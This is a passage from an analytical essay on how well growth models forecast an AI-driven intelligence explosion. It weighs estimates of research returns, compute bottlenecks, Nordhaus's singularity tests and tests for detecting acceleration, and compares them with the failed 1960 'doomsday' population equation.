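In the lower equation, better software helps only if there is enough computing power to exploit it. Let *A* and *T* both start at 1 and triple every year. After four years both are 81, and both equations give a capability of 6,561. The equations match throughout those four years, so no data from that period could distinguish them. If the developer then stops buying chips while software triples once more, capability triples to 19,683 under the upper equation but stays at 6,561 under the lower one.

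The lower equation is an extreme case, but there is evidence of a milder version. Cunningham and colleagues cite a finding by Hans Gundlach and others that the algorithms for initial training improved about 2.5-fold a year at the largest scales and only 1.5-fold at small ones. If research effort tripled each year, *r* would be about 0.8 at the largest scales and 0.4 at small ones.

But developers knew that they would soon have more chips, so they had good reason to look for methods that work well with many chips. With a fixed stock, they would look for different methods and might find them. We cannot tell from past data whether they would succeed, because no leading developer has yet had to work for years with a fixed stock.

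Ho and Whitfill therefore want experiments. One would give researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and compare how much each researcher improves the software. Another would check whether methods found in small training runs still work in large ones. They acknowledge that the main difficulty is computing power, because testing a method at the largest scale takes as much of it as a leading company's own training run.

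### One data set and two answers about bottlenecks

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to find out whether extra research labour can make up for a shortage of chips for experiments. They used 27 observations of spending by OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one company in one year.

Over this period computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If companies respond to such a change by buying a great deal more computing per researcher, that suggests that one can replace the other. Whitfill and Wu fitted

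ln(research computing per employee) = constant + σ × ln(wage / price of computing)

where σ is the elasticity of substitution. If it is above 1, labour can stand in for computing, and an *r* above 1 is enough for an explosion. If it is below 1, a fixed stock of chips limits research however many AI researchers there are. An explosion would then require β to be negative, which means that ideas get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu find that implausible.

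The first fit gave a σ of 2.58, well within the explosive range. A second fit replaced raw computing power with the number of near-frontier experiments, since researchers may learn little from small experiments and need ones close in size to the company's largest models. Such experiments grow more expensive over time because the models grow faster than computing gets cheaper. This fit gave a σ of −0.10. The theory rules out negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without extra experiments.

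So the same companies and years support opposite conclusions, depending on how the model is structured. The data can't show which structure is right, because Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research computing. They took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research computing as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company in every year. The number of near-frontier experiments is research computing divided by training computing, so it never changes in their data, and nobody can learn from the data how companies behave when it does. They admit in a footnote that the near-frontier estimate could be badly wrong for this reason.

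The ratio is in dispute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went to experiments and 10 percent to final training runs. By that estimate, experiments used nine times as much computing as final training runs, rather than a third as much. Using the wrong ratio would not harm the estimates if the true ratio had stayed constant, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did.

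The estimate of 2.58 from the version with raw computing power is also uncertain, because σ fell to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of computing differently. They call the results of this check qualitatively similar, but chips become a bottleneck when σ is below 1.

Ho and Whitfill consider the case in between, where σ is exactly 1. In that case, only labour's share of research spending, about a third, counts towards the feedback loop. Their central estimates of *r* fall from 1.2–1.9 to 0.4–0.6, so the loop fades in every field.

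### What the 15 percent threshold rests on

Cunningham and colleagues combined several such estimates to ask whether AI progress already sustains its own acceleration. Their condition adds up the two ways in which better software affects the pace of further discoveries:

(response of discovery to software quality) + (response of discovery to AI capability) × (response of AI capability to software quality) > 1

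In the Jones equation, the response of discovery to software quality is 1 − β. AI capability affects discovery through research effort, whose contribution is λ. The condition becomes

1 − β + λ × (response of effort to capability) × (response of capability to software quality) > 1

and rearranging it gives the earlier form, in which *r* times the two responses must exceed 1.

Next they set *r* to 1, because software efficiency and research effort both roughly tripled each year. They estimated the response of capability to software with the Epoch Capabilities Index. Across many models, the index rises by about 4.5 points with each doubling of training computation, or 6.5 points for each unit of the natural logarithm. They assumed that better software has the same effect as more computation. The remaining term must then be above 1/6.5, or about 15 percent more research effort for each point.

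The estimate that the actual gain was 9 percent per index point comes from a survey in which Anthropic's engineers said that Claude Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues assumed no productivity gain at the start of 2025 and spread the fourfold increase over the 16 points that the index had risen since then.

The threshold is sensitive to the pace of software progress. Cunningham and colleagues list three estimates of that pace, and the table gives the threshold for each, still assuming that research effort triples every year.

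| Yearly improvement in software | *r* | Gain in research effort needed per point |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 1.0 | 15 percent |
| 3.5-fold | 1.1 | 13 percent |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7 percent |

With tenfold progress, the threshold falls below 9 percent, and AI would already have crossed it. The conclusion reverses at about sevenfold progress.

Cunningham and colleagues think the 9 percent is too high, so the reversed conclusion is not necessarily the better one. A METR survey of technical workers found gains of only 1.4 to 2 times. A doubling of productivity spread over the same 16 points is about 4 percent per point, below every threshold in the table. Research needs chips as well as people, so making staff four times as productive does not multiply research effort by four.

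The 9 percent is also an average over a year and a half, and AI probably helped little at the start of that period. If the whole fourfold gain came with the last eight points, the figure for those points would be about 18 percent, above even the 15 percent threshold. The average is therefore a poor guide to whether AI has crossed the threshold, which depends on the latest point.

Cunningham and colleagues call their calibration very rough. Chan and colleagues cite it but write, without that caveat, that productivity gains have not yet reached the threshold. The evidence supports a weaker claim, that the average gain is below the threshold if we use the most common estimate of software progress and a generous estimate of productivity.

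### Which years to fit

METR estimates that the time horizon has doubled about every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. All three estimates come from fitting the same type of curve to the same data with different starting dates. A longer period includes more models, so one unusual model affects the result less. A shorter period is better if the growth rate changed along the way, and Ho and Whitfill suggest that software progress may have sped up when companies began to build reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. But a modeller who picks the starting date after looking at the data can easily mistake a lucky run of models for a new trend.

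The falling doubling times do not determine the structure either. They would appear early in a hyperbolic curve, where the growth rate keeps rising, but also if the growth rate rose once, around 2024, and then stayed constant. These two possibilities lead to different forecasts for 2030.

Chan and colleagues use the faster, recent trend when they write that AI may complete projects of several months by mid-2028. Starting from five hours in January 2026, the trend since 2019 would give about 125 hours by then, or three working weeks. They call the extrapolation tentative and mention the slower early trend in the same note, so readers can redo the calculation.

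Measurement errors affect the estimated doubling time less than the choice of period does. METR's correction of March 2026 lowered its estimates for recent models by up to 20 percent, which is about a third of a doubling, or a month's progress at the fastest rate. If the last model in a two-year series were lowered by the full 20 percent and the first not at all, a doubling time of 89 days would become 93. Starting the series in 2019 instead of 2024 makes the doubling time more than twice as long.

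### Whether fitted data can also count as support

Suppose a modeller fits a growth equation to the time horizons of 2019 to 2025, then points out how well it reproduces them. Many scientists would object that she has used the same data both to set the parameters and to support the model. Climate scientists call this double counting, and many of them hold that support for a model must come from data that were not used to set its parameters.

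The philosophers Katie Steele and Charlotte Werndl disputed this in *Climate Models, Calibration, and Confirmation* (2013). They start from the idea that data support whichever hypothesis made the data more probable. On that view, the same data can be used both to fit a model and to test it, because fitting already compares hypotheses. It shows which parameter values made the data most probable, and the same data can be used to compare model structures in the same way.

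For example, two model structures might each have one parameter with ten possible values, all equally plausible beforehand. Five of the values in structure X would have produced the observed data, but only one of the values in structure Y would have. After fitting, both match the data perfectly, so comparing only their best fits would show no difference. But the data were five times as probable under X, so they support X over Y even though the modeller also used them to set X's parameter.

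By the same reasoning, a good fit is no evidence for a model that could have fit any data. Cunningham and colleagues set *r* equal to the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of research effort. Some value of *r* would have reproduced any two growth rates, so the equation's match with past growth doesn't support it, and they don't claim that it does. Similarly, each of the three curves through five points could match the data, so the match is little help in choosing between them.

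Economists have also argued about where parameters should come from. In the 1980s Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott built a model of booms and recessions and set most of its parameters from long-run averages and studies of households and firms. They then checked whether the simulated economy fluctuated as the American one had. Most of the parameters did not come from the fluctuations used to test the model, which largely avoids double counting. Kydland and Prescott regarded every such model as a simplification that a strict enough test would reject, and they asked whether it could answer a particular question instead of seeking the best possible statistical fit.

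Lars Hansen and James Heckman replied in *The Empirical Foundations of Calibration* (1996) that economists have no stock of ready-made numbers to plug into a new model. An elasticity estimated for one group of workers under one set of conditions may not apply to a whole economy. They also objected that calibrated models often come without a measure of how uncertain the parameters are, and they wanted modellers to estimate parameters formally and report the errors.

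Both objections apply to models of AI. *GATE* takes its elasticity of 0.61 from the wider economy, and nobody has shown that this value holds inside an AI laboratory. Ho and Whitfill did what Hansen and Heckman asked and estimated *r* from data on AI, with intervals. Chan and colleagues print those intervals in a note and say that the uncertainty is substantial, but their calculation uses only the averages of the central values and gives 17 months without an interval. The values of *r* behind that result run from 0.38 to 3.21, and at the lower end the tenfold speed-up never happens.

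## What counts as evidence before the outcome is known

Even the best available estimates of *r* allow both an AI research loop that fades and one that explodes. A sceptic could go further and say that nothing anyone observes today can show whether a model of AI in 2040 is any good. The argument runs as follows:

1. The only way to validate a model is to compare its predictions with outcomes.
2. Long-run models of AI have no outcomes to compare with, because the events they describe have not happened.
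3. So nobody can validate these models yet.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but both premises are open to challenge.

### Whether validation requires outcomes

Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994) argue in *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences* that nobody can validate a model of a natural system, even when outcomes are available. Natural systems are open, so things outside the model can always affect them. Different models can also produce the same results, so a correct prediction does not show which model is right. Concluding that a model is true because its prediction came true is the fallacy of affirming the consequent. For example, suppose a model predicts that AI progress will speed up if *r* is above 1 after full automation. Seeing progress speed up would not show that *r* is above 1, because progress could also speed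 up with *r* below 1 if companies bought more chips.

By this standard, even a model that got every year up to 2040 right would fail. Models of groundwater fail it too, so the standard is no reason to trust models of AI less. Oreskes and colleagues still accept that agreement between prediction and observation partly confirms a model, and that people can judge models relative to one another. They think the main value of models is heuristic, meaning that models help people think about a problem.

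Other scientists use the word "validation" for less demanding checks. Rykiel (1996), in *Testing ecological models*, found that some authors called validation essential, some called it impossible, and others held that a model can only be shown to be invalid. People with such different standards can agree about everything a model gets right and wrong and still disagree about whether it is valid.

In a 2009 article on climate models, the philosopher of science Wendy Parker suggested that climate scientists test whether a model is adequate for a particular purpose, since they already know that their models are false in many details. She developed the idea in 2020 in *Model Evaluation: An Adequacy-for-Purpose View*. Whether a model is adequate depends on how well it represents the world and also on who uses it, how and in what circumstances.

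Suppose that a government needs two years to prepare for an intelligence explosion and will start preparing if the chance of one within three years is above 5 percent. A model that gives 30 percent when the right figure is 15 percent is adequate for this decision, because both figures are above 5 percent, but it would not be adequate for an investor who needs to know the year it will happen.

Modellers still need evidence under Parker's view. They have to ask what they would expect to observe if the model were adequate for the purpose, and then check whether they observe it. A good match with past data helps only if it bears on that purpose. The constant-doubling equation's fit to past time horizons is better evidence about next spring, when companies will probably still be using similar methods, than about 2040, when AI may be doing the research.

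After their predictions fail, modellers may choose a purpose that is easier to meet. Someone whose model gave the wrong year can always say that it was only meant to provide insight. To prevent this, modellers should state the model's purpose in advance, along with a result that would show the model to be inadequate for it.

### Credible worlds

Some theoretical models make no testable predictions. The economist Robert Sugden defended them in *Credible Worlds* (2000), using Schelling's model of segregation as one of his main examples. He describes such a model as an imaginary world that the modeller has built. People who have found the same cause of segregation in several real cities may reasonably expect to find it in another. Sugden thinks they can reason similarly from an imaginary city to a real one if the imaginary city is credible, meaning that it could be real given what we know about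 how the world works.

Han and colleagues' race between AI developers has some credibility in this sense, because companies want to finish first, tests take time, and managers watch their rivals. A reader who finds the imagined race believable may suspect that real developers are in a similar trap.

One objection is that credibility is not evidence. A modeller decides what is in the imaginary city and will usually publish the version in which the mechanism works, whereas a researcher who studies a real city may find that the expected cause is absent. More imaginary cities from modellers with the same intuitions would add little evidence.

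Credible models can also contradict each other. Two of the newer race models have conflicting results on whether fear of a shared catastrophe restrains rivals, though both start from believable assumptions. Credibility can also mislead. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported in 1983 that they had asked one group of professional forecasters for the probability of a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by a break in relations with the United States, and another group for the probability of a break in relations alone. The first group gave the higher probability. The added detail made the story more believable, although it could only make it less probable. A long scenario of AI development that gives a believable reason for each step can mislead in the same way.

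Sugden's defence works best for claims about what could happen. If someone says that competition between developers can never make all of them worse off, a good reply is one credible model in which it does.

### Testing a long-run model now

A model that describes AI in 2040 usually implies something about next year too, which is a reason to reject the sceptic's other premise, that only the final outcome matters. Next year's results can help us choose between models if those models predict different results.

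Suppose three people model a laboratory's software efficiency. In the steady model, it doubles every year indefinitely. In the explosion model, it doubles every year for two years, then grows faster in the third, when AI takes over the research. In the plateau model, progress is already ending. The first two models give an 80 percent probability that efficiency will roughly quadruple over the next two years, and the plateau model gives 20 percent.

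Two years later, efficiency has roughly quadrupled. The likelihood ratio measures how strongly this result supports one model over another. It is the probability that the first model gave to the result, divided by the probability that the second gave. For the explosion model against the plateau model it is 80/20, or 4. For the explosion model against the steady model it is 80/80, or 1, so the correct prediction supports neither over the other.

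Now suppose the laboratory lets AI systems run a research project without human researchers for three months. The explosion model gives a 70 percent probability that the systems will make at least half as much progress as a human team, and the other two models each give 10 percent. The AI systems succeed. The table shows how a reader who began with the probabilities in the first column should update them, if the two results are independent given each model.

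| Model | At the start | After two years of growth | After the project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 40 percent | 57 percent | 21 percent |
| Explosion | 20 percent | 29 percent | 74 percent |
| Plateau | 40 percent | 14 percent | 5 percent |

After the two years of growth, the explosion model's probability rose from 20 to 29 percent, but only because the plateau model had become less probable. The steady model was still twice as probable as the explosion model. Supporters of the explosion model could truthfully say that an explosion had become more likely, but they would still have no evidence that growth would speed up rather than stay steady.

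The philosopher Deborah Mayo has a related idea, the severe test, which a model would probably fail if it were wrong. If the explosion model is wrong because growth will stay steady, it had an 80 percent chance of passing the two-year test but only a 10 percent chance of passing the test of AI-run research, so only the second test is severe.

The research project is informative because it concerns the part of the model that produces the explosion. Before the third year arrives, people can test whether AI systems can do the work it depends on. The sceptic still has a point about anything in a model that has no effect until later. For example, the highest software quality that physics allows could determine how an explosion ends but make no measurable difference today.

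### Nordhaus's tests for an economic singularity

The economist William Nordhaus made the most systematic attempt to find such early signs. Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, calls it a singularity when annual economic growth passes 20 percent. In his model, businesses produce output with labour and with information capital, such as computers and software. Labour grows slowly or not at all, while information capital becomes more productive at a steady, rapid rate. Output then grows at

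(capital's share × growth of effective capital) + (labour's share × growth of labour)

where effective capital is the amount of capital multiplied by its productivity, and the shares are shares of national income.

The outcome then depends on the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital. If it is below 1, the shortage of labour holds production back and capital's share falls towards zero, so better computers eventually stop mattering. If it is above 1, businesses shift towards capital, and its share rises towards 100 percent. Since the economy also produces the capital, more output means more capital, which raises output again, and growth keeps accelerating. In a simulation with constant labour, capital productivity growing at 10 percent a year and an elasticity of 1.25, growth exceeds the chart's range after about 70 years.

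Nordhaus also considered whether consumers could cause rapid growth by spending a growing share of their money on goods that technology makes cheaper. In American data on 89 categories of spending since 1929, categories with faster-falling prices tended to lose a little of their share, which slowed growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year. Even a shift toward the cheaper goods could not have caused a singularity in his model, so his main tests concern production.

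| What the model implies before a singularity | What Nordhaus found for the United States | His verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The elasticity of substitution between labour and capital is above 1 | Close to 1, and too uncertain to place on either side | Ambiguous |
| Productivity growth rises | It peaked in the 1950s and was about 1 percent a year in 2000–2014 | Negative |
| Capital's share of income rises | Up about half a percentage point a year since 2000 | Positive |
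| Capital grows faster and faster relative to output | The ratio of capital to output had fallen slowly since 1960 | Negative |
| Information capital makes up more of all capital | Its share rose, although that of computers and related equipment had recently fallen | Positive |
| If official figures miss improvements in information technology, productivity speeds up in the industries that use it | No broad speed-up | Negative |

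For the two positive results, Nordhaus estimated how long the trends would take to reach the levels associated with a singularity. In his simulation, growth passes 20 percent when capital's share passes 80 percent. At its recent rate of increase, capital's share would pass 80 percent around 2100, give or take 20 years. The share of information capital would take more than a century to reach its corresponding level. He concluded that the singularity was not near. The final version of the paper is Nordhaus (2021).

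These results are good evidence against a singularity that was already building up gradually before 2015, but much weaker evidence against a sudden one. Suppose one model has software progress exploding around 2030 and another has no explosion this century. Both would have predicted slow productivity growth up to 2014, so the likelihood ratio between them is close to 1. Extending a trend in a straight line also assumes it will not speed up, which is the point in dispute.

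The tests also concern a different mechanism from the one in the Jones equation. In Nordhaus's simulation, the productivity of capital grows by 10 percent a year throughout, and AI never speeds up research. The acceleration comes entirely from replacing labour with capital. His model does not include the returns to research effort, *r*, so his results cannot show whether *r* is above 1.

One can therefore accept Nordhaus's data and still expect explosive growth. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reports his estimate of a century or more, which he reached by extending economic trends. It also cites a 2023 review by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who weighed twelve arguments about what AI might do to those trends and gave even odds of explosive growth by 2100.

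### The tests in 2026

Nordhaus wanted his tests to provide a running scoreboard, and one now exists. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's web page *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) follows 12 indicators, three of them from his list. As of 1 July 2026, the lab rated six as neutral, including growth in output and productivity, four as mild evidence of an AI-driven transformation, and two as strong evidence. It saw no decisive evidence overall.

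To rate an indicator, the lab fits a trend to data up to 2019 and simulates how far the indicator would normally move from its 2010 level. A value at or above the 80th percentile of the simulations counts as mild evidence, and one at or above the 95th as strong. If nothing had changed since 2010, about one in five indicators would reach at least the mild level by chance, or two to three out of 12. Six reached it, but several of the indicators overlap, so this is weaker evidence than six separate results would be.

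The two strong ratings went to capital's share of income and to the share of software and research in business assets. Both had been rising for years and kept rising. The lab compares them with their 2010 levels, so an old trend that continues can count as strong evidence. The lab chose this baseline deliberately because it considers a lasting trend informative. But such a trend could easily have continued without transformative AI, so the likelihood ratio may be close to 1 even when the rating is "strong".

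The lab dropped three of Nordhaus's tests, two because the data are hard to obtain and the third, the ratio of capital to output, because it was unsure which way the ratio should move. Nordhaus expected it to rise, but the lab points out that each unit of capital should eventually produce more output, which would make it fall. Under Nordhaus's own equations, the direction seems to depend on how statisticians measure capital. Near the singularity, output becomes proportional to capital multiplied by its productivity, so the ratio falls if they count machines without regard to quality. If they adjust fully for quality, the ratio rises at first and then levels off. Anyone using the ratio as a test would first have to work out which method the official figures use.

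### Looking for acceleration directly

Economic statistics may respond late, so one could look for acceleration in AI progress itself. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (2025) proposes a test based on the quantity

*p* = percentage change in the speed of improvement / percentage change in the level of capability

Under steady exponential growth, *p* is 1, because the speed doubles when the level doubles. Under the fully automated Jones equation, it is 1 + λ − β, or 1.39 in the 17-month example. The test estimates *p* over a moving window of time and checks whether it is above 1. Claiming a singularity also requires showing that physical limits such as power and memory do not constrain growth. Ruling one out requires showing that *p* is at most 1 in every period and that the assumed limits are real.

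These conditions are useful to have in advance, but the result depends on the scale used to measure capability. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, each doubling of training computation adds about the same number of points, so steady exponential growth in computation would appear as a straight line, and *p* would be about 0 instead of 1. A *p* below 1 on such an index would therefore not rule out acceleration. Even if *p* were above 1, AI might not be causing the acceleration, because *p* can also rise when developers buy chips faster.

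Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, argues that rapid progress is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence of a self-amplifying loop. His model compares two effects of a small improvement in AI's research ability:

*R* = χ*a*/σ

Here *a* is how much the improvement could raise later research productivity, χ (chi) is the fraction of that gain that remains after testing and deployment, and σ is how much harder the improvement makes further progress. (This σ is unrelated to the elasticity of substitution.) If *R* is above 1, the effects of small improvements grow from one generation of AI systems to the next.

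Such growth can be hard to detect. Suppose that *R* is 1.2 and that an improvement takes six months to produce a better AI researcher. The effect of a small improvement can then grow by at most 20 percent every six months, however fast the research goes, so it needs at least 23 months to double. During that time, a laboratory with an *R* of 0.8 and more chips could easily progress faster. Burtsev therefore recommends estimating the parts of *R* over several generations of AI systems instead of relying on the slope of benchmark scores. Existing tests do not show how much an improvement in AI's research ability raises the productivity of later AI development.

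### When discoveries arrive at random

The Jones equation treats progress as smooth, so it gives a single date when software quality becomes infinite. In *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) instead modeled progress as separate discoveries made at random times. Each discovery improves software by the same percentage, and better software makes the next discovery arrive sooner on average.

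Take the 17-month example and let each discovery double software quality. The time until quality becomes infinite, in months, is

4.5 × (*e*₀ + 0.76*e*₁ + 0.76²*e*₂ + …)

where every *e* is an independent random number with an average of 1, drawn from the exponential distribution that describes waiting times for events such as radioactive decays. If every *e* equalled 1, the sum would be the 19 months that the earlier calculation gave. With random values, 19 months is only the average. The explosion has a 5 percent chance of coming before 9.7 months and a 5 percent chance of coming after 31.9. The range is so wide because the first four waits account for about two thirds of the expected time, and good or bad luck in so few waits doesn't average out.

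Randomness does not affect whether the explosion happens in this model. It is certain if *r* is above 1 and impossible otherwise.

As the date approaches, the forecast becomes more precise in absolute terms, but its relative uncertainty stays the same, because after each discovery the rest of the process is a copy of the whole process running 1.31 times as fast. Once software has doubled five times, the expected remaining time is 4.9 months and the 90 percent range is 2.5 to 8.3 months. The upper end is 3.3 times the lower end, as it was at the start.

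This matters for anyone who needs time to respond. Li and colleagues calculate that a 12-month response must begin while the expected doubling time is at least 5.6 months to have a 95 percent chance of being ready before the explosion. The example starts at 4.5 months, so even a response begun on the first day would be too late to have that chance.

All of this assumes that the parameters are known exactly. Li and colleagues also tried one of Ho and Whitfill's wide intervals for *r*, using the smooth version of the equation. The distribution they chose to match the interval gives a 74 percent probability that *r* is above 1. If it is, the median wait is about 17 months, but there is a 15 percent chance of waiting more than five years. The average wait is infinite, because the wait grows without limit as *r* gets closer to 1, so a modeller using such a distribution has no average date to report.

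### How early an observer could tell

Li and colleagues then asked how soon an observer could distinguish this acceleration from steady exponential growth. To make the task as easy as they could, they assumed that the observer sees every discovery and the exact time it arrives, knows the initial rate of discovery, and knows how much each discovery would speed up the next if progress were accelerating. The observer decides once, after a fixed number of discoveries, and must have at most a 5 percent chance of error whether progress is accelerating or growing at a steady exponential rate.

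When each discovery has only a small effect on the rate, the number of discoveries needed is approximately

*n* = 3.19 × ℓ^(−2/3)

where ℓ is the increase in the natural logarithm of the discovery rate after each discovery. If ℓ is eight times smaller, the observer needs four times as many discoveries. The table gives exact results for the 17-month example, with times in months.

| Each discovery improves software by | Average time to explosion | 90 percent range | Discoveries needed | Average time left after the decision |
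|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 16.7 | 15.5 to 17.9 | 130 | 10.1 |
| 10 percent | 17.0 | 13.4 to 21.0 | 30 | 5.6 |
| 100 percent | 19.0 | 9.7 to 31.9 | 9 | 1.7 |
| 900 percent | 25.2 | 6.9 to 57.0 | 5 | 0.3 |

(The averages differ because Li and colleagues hold the initial growth rate fixed, and large discoveries involve a longer wait for the first one.)

If progress consists of many small discoveries, the observer can recognise the acceleration with most of the time still left. If each discovery doubles software quality, the observer needs to see nine, and by then progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start. An observer who doesn't know the initial rate would probably need about 60 percent more discoveries, although Li and colleagues have not proved this. If the acceleration could be arbitrarily slight, no fixed number of discoveries would be enough.

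These results are theorems that follow from the model's assumptions, so they provide no evidence that an intelligence explosion will happen or that it would take 17 months. Li and colleagues describe their numbers as illustrations, not forecasts. The model assumes that discoveries are independent, that none makes software worse, and that λ − β never changes. It also leaves out computing power and data. Adding a fixed delay between a discovery and its use in research removes the finite-time singularity from the smooth version, although growth still becomes faster than exponential.

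The size of a discovery is a particular problem because it determines whether the observer has ten months of warning or about a week, yet nobody knows how to measure it. Even counting discoveries is difficult. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts produced by one of its models, and three were withdrawn a day later because of a sign error. Li and colleagues use this case to show how far real records are from the complete list of discoveries that their observer sees.

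The theorem on detection also applies only to observers who know only the arrival times of discoveries. It shows that no cleverer analysis of those times could do better, but a real observer may have other information. An AI company could run controlled trials of how much each new system speeds up its research, and outside assessors could compare the results from one system to the next. Such trials might reveal a strengthening loop before the arrival times did.

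## How earlier long-run models fared once outcomes came in

It is too early to test models of AI in 2040, but several older long-run models covered years that have now passed. The most relevant one used almost the same equation as the Jones model under full automation, and its curve reached infinity in November 2026.

### The doomsday equation

Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois published "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" in the journal Science in 1960. Biologists usually assumed that crowding slows a population's growth, as it does for fruit flies in a bottle. The three argued that people are different because they communicate and cooperate. A larger population might then cope better with its environment and grow faster:

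(d*N*/d*t*)/*N* = *a*₀ × *N*^(1/*k*)

Here *N* is the number of people, and *a*₀ and *k* are parameters. The three fitted them to 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958. The best value of *k* was 0.99, which makes the growth rate almost exactly proportional to the population. With *t* as the year, the solution is

*N* = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − *t*)^0.99

Under full automation, the Jones equation has the same form, with a growth rate proportional to *A*^(λ−β). Von Foerster's fit corresponds to a λ − β of about 1, compared with 0.39 in the 17-month example.

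The curve becomes infinite at 2026.87, which is in mid-November, and von Foerster's paper gave that date a margin of error of 5.5 years either way. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen says in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026) that the exact day was a joke, because 13 November was von Foerster's birthday.

The table compares the curve with current United Nations estimates, in billions of people. It also shows what a much simpler model would have predicted by assuming steady growth of 2 percent a year from 1960, roughly the rate of the 1950s.

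| Year | Doomsday curve | Steady 2 percent growth | UN estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.0 | 4.1 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.4 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.6 | 6.2 |
| 2020 | 27 | 9.8 | 7.9 |

Pielke (2026) points out in *Doomsday Friday* that the curve gives more than 200 billion people for doomsday. The UN estimate for 2026 is about 8.3 billion.

### Why the early checks did not help

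For about thirty years the forecast looked good. In 1975 the mathematician James Serrin checked it in "Is Doomsday on Target?" and found that the population was keeping up with the curve. Umpleby, in *Papers on World Population*, lists his own note of 1987 under the title "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". The population was even ahead of the curve in 1994, about halfway to the date, according to Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*

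The economist Javier Birchenall looked back at the forecast in Science in October 2026. Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth's Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026) reports that he found it consistently beat conventional demographic projections, which repeatedly underestimated population growth in the 1960s and 1970s.

A forecast of steady 2 percent growth would also have passed Serrin's check, and its figure for 1975 was closer, so the check was not a severe test of the claim that growth would keep accelerating. Being ahead of schedule also meant that the curve's forecast was off. It was about 12 percent too low in 1975, compared with a typical error of 7 percent on the data used to fit it.

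Checking growth rates would have been more informative. On the curve, yearly growth is 0.99 divided by the number of years left, so it should have risen from 1.5 percent in 1960 to 1.9 percent in 1975 and 2.7 percent in 1990. Actual growth peaked at about 2.3 percent in 1963, according to IBTimes UK's *End of the World Prediction*. It fell to about 1.9 percent by 1975 and 1.7 percent by 1990. Growth was falling almost from the start, when the curve required it to rise, but the population stayed ahead of the curve for three decades because growth began so far above the curve's rate.

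Serrin could not have settled the matter this way in 1975, because population estimates were rougher then and a few years of slightly slower growth might have been temporary. Still, the example suggests watching whether the doubling time of AI time horizons keeps shrinking, because the horizons could stay close to an explosive forecast for a while after the shrinking stops.

Cohen described the timing in Popular Science's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026): "He got the picture right just as that picture ceased to be right."

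### An error margin that left out the main error

The margin of 5.5 years covered uncertainty about the parameters, assuming the structure was right, and even then it was probably too narrow. Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette later fitted similar curves to data up to 2000, trying explosion dates of 2030, 2040 and 2050. All three gave decent fits, according to Yakovenko's *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (2025). Data from long before a singularity always leave large errors in the fitted parameters, however well the curve fits, as Drozd-Rzoska, Sojecka and Rzoska explain in *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025).

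Von Foerster and his co-authors made a bigger mistake in the structure of their model, by assuming that more people would always mean faster population growth. That stopped being true when families began to have fewer children as incomes rose, schooling spread and people moved to cities. No margin of error calculated from the old data could have allowed for this change, because the data predated it.

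Comparing forecasts would not have revealed the mistake either. *Population Growth, Energy Use, and the Implications* (2018) describes a separate calculation, published in 1975, that also put doomsday in 2026, 54 years after 1972. The 1975 calculation made the same mistake of assuming that growth speeds up in proportion to population.

People could also keep using the formula by moving its date. *Hominid evolution* (2010) used a later singularity and still found no clear departure from the formula. With the original parameters, the curve had reached 10.9 billion by 2010, when the world had about 7 billion people. People can keep using a forecast for a long time if they move its date whenever growth falls short, but they learn little from it.

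Yakovenko has since replaced the population explosion with a peak. His curve fits the data from 1700 to 2023, reaches a maximum of 8.23 billion people in 2030, and falls to 5.8 billion by 2062. The UN expects a peak of about 10.3 billion in the 2080s, and its estimate for 2026 is already slightly above Yakovenko's maximum, though he used World Bank figures, which are a little lower. He made the curve turn down to stop it from reaching infinity, but many other curves would also avoid that. The fit to past data gives little reason to expect the steep fall after the peak.

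Birchenall concludes that von Foerster mistook the conditions of one period for a law. He calculates that someone extrapolating Neolithic trends in 200 BCE would have expected the population to reach today's level by the year 1000. According to Alto Adige's *Un flop la stima del 1960 sulla crescita record della popolazione*, he recommends the same caution about AI, where current progress can be real and important without leading to ever faster growth.

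This is sound advice, but it doesn't show whether AI progress will accelerate. Drozd-Rzoska and colleagues go further and infer from the population record that AI, too, can avoid a singularity. The inference is weak because population growth slowed for reasons that have no obvious counterpart in software. The case is more useful for identifying the assumption in an AI model that plays the same role as "more people, faster growth" in von Foerster's. In the Jones equation, the assumption is that better software leads to more research effort, and it could fail because of bottlenecks in chips, experiments or unautomated tasks.

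### Roodman's model of world output

World output once grew even more steeply than population. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) reports that from the year 1 to 1973, output was roughly proportional to 1/(*t*₀ − *t*)², where *t*₀ is the explosion date. David Roodman studied this kind of growth in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), written for Open Philanthropy.

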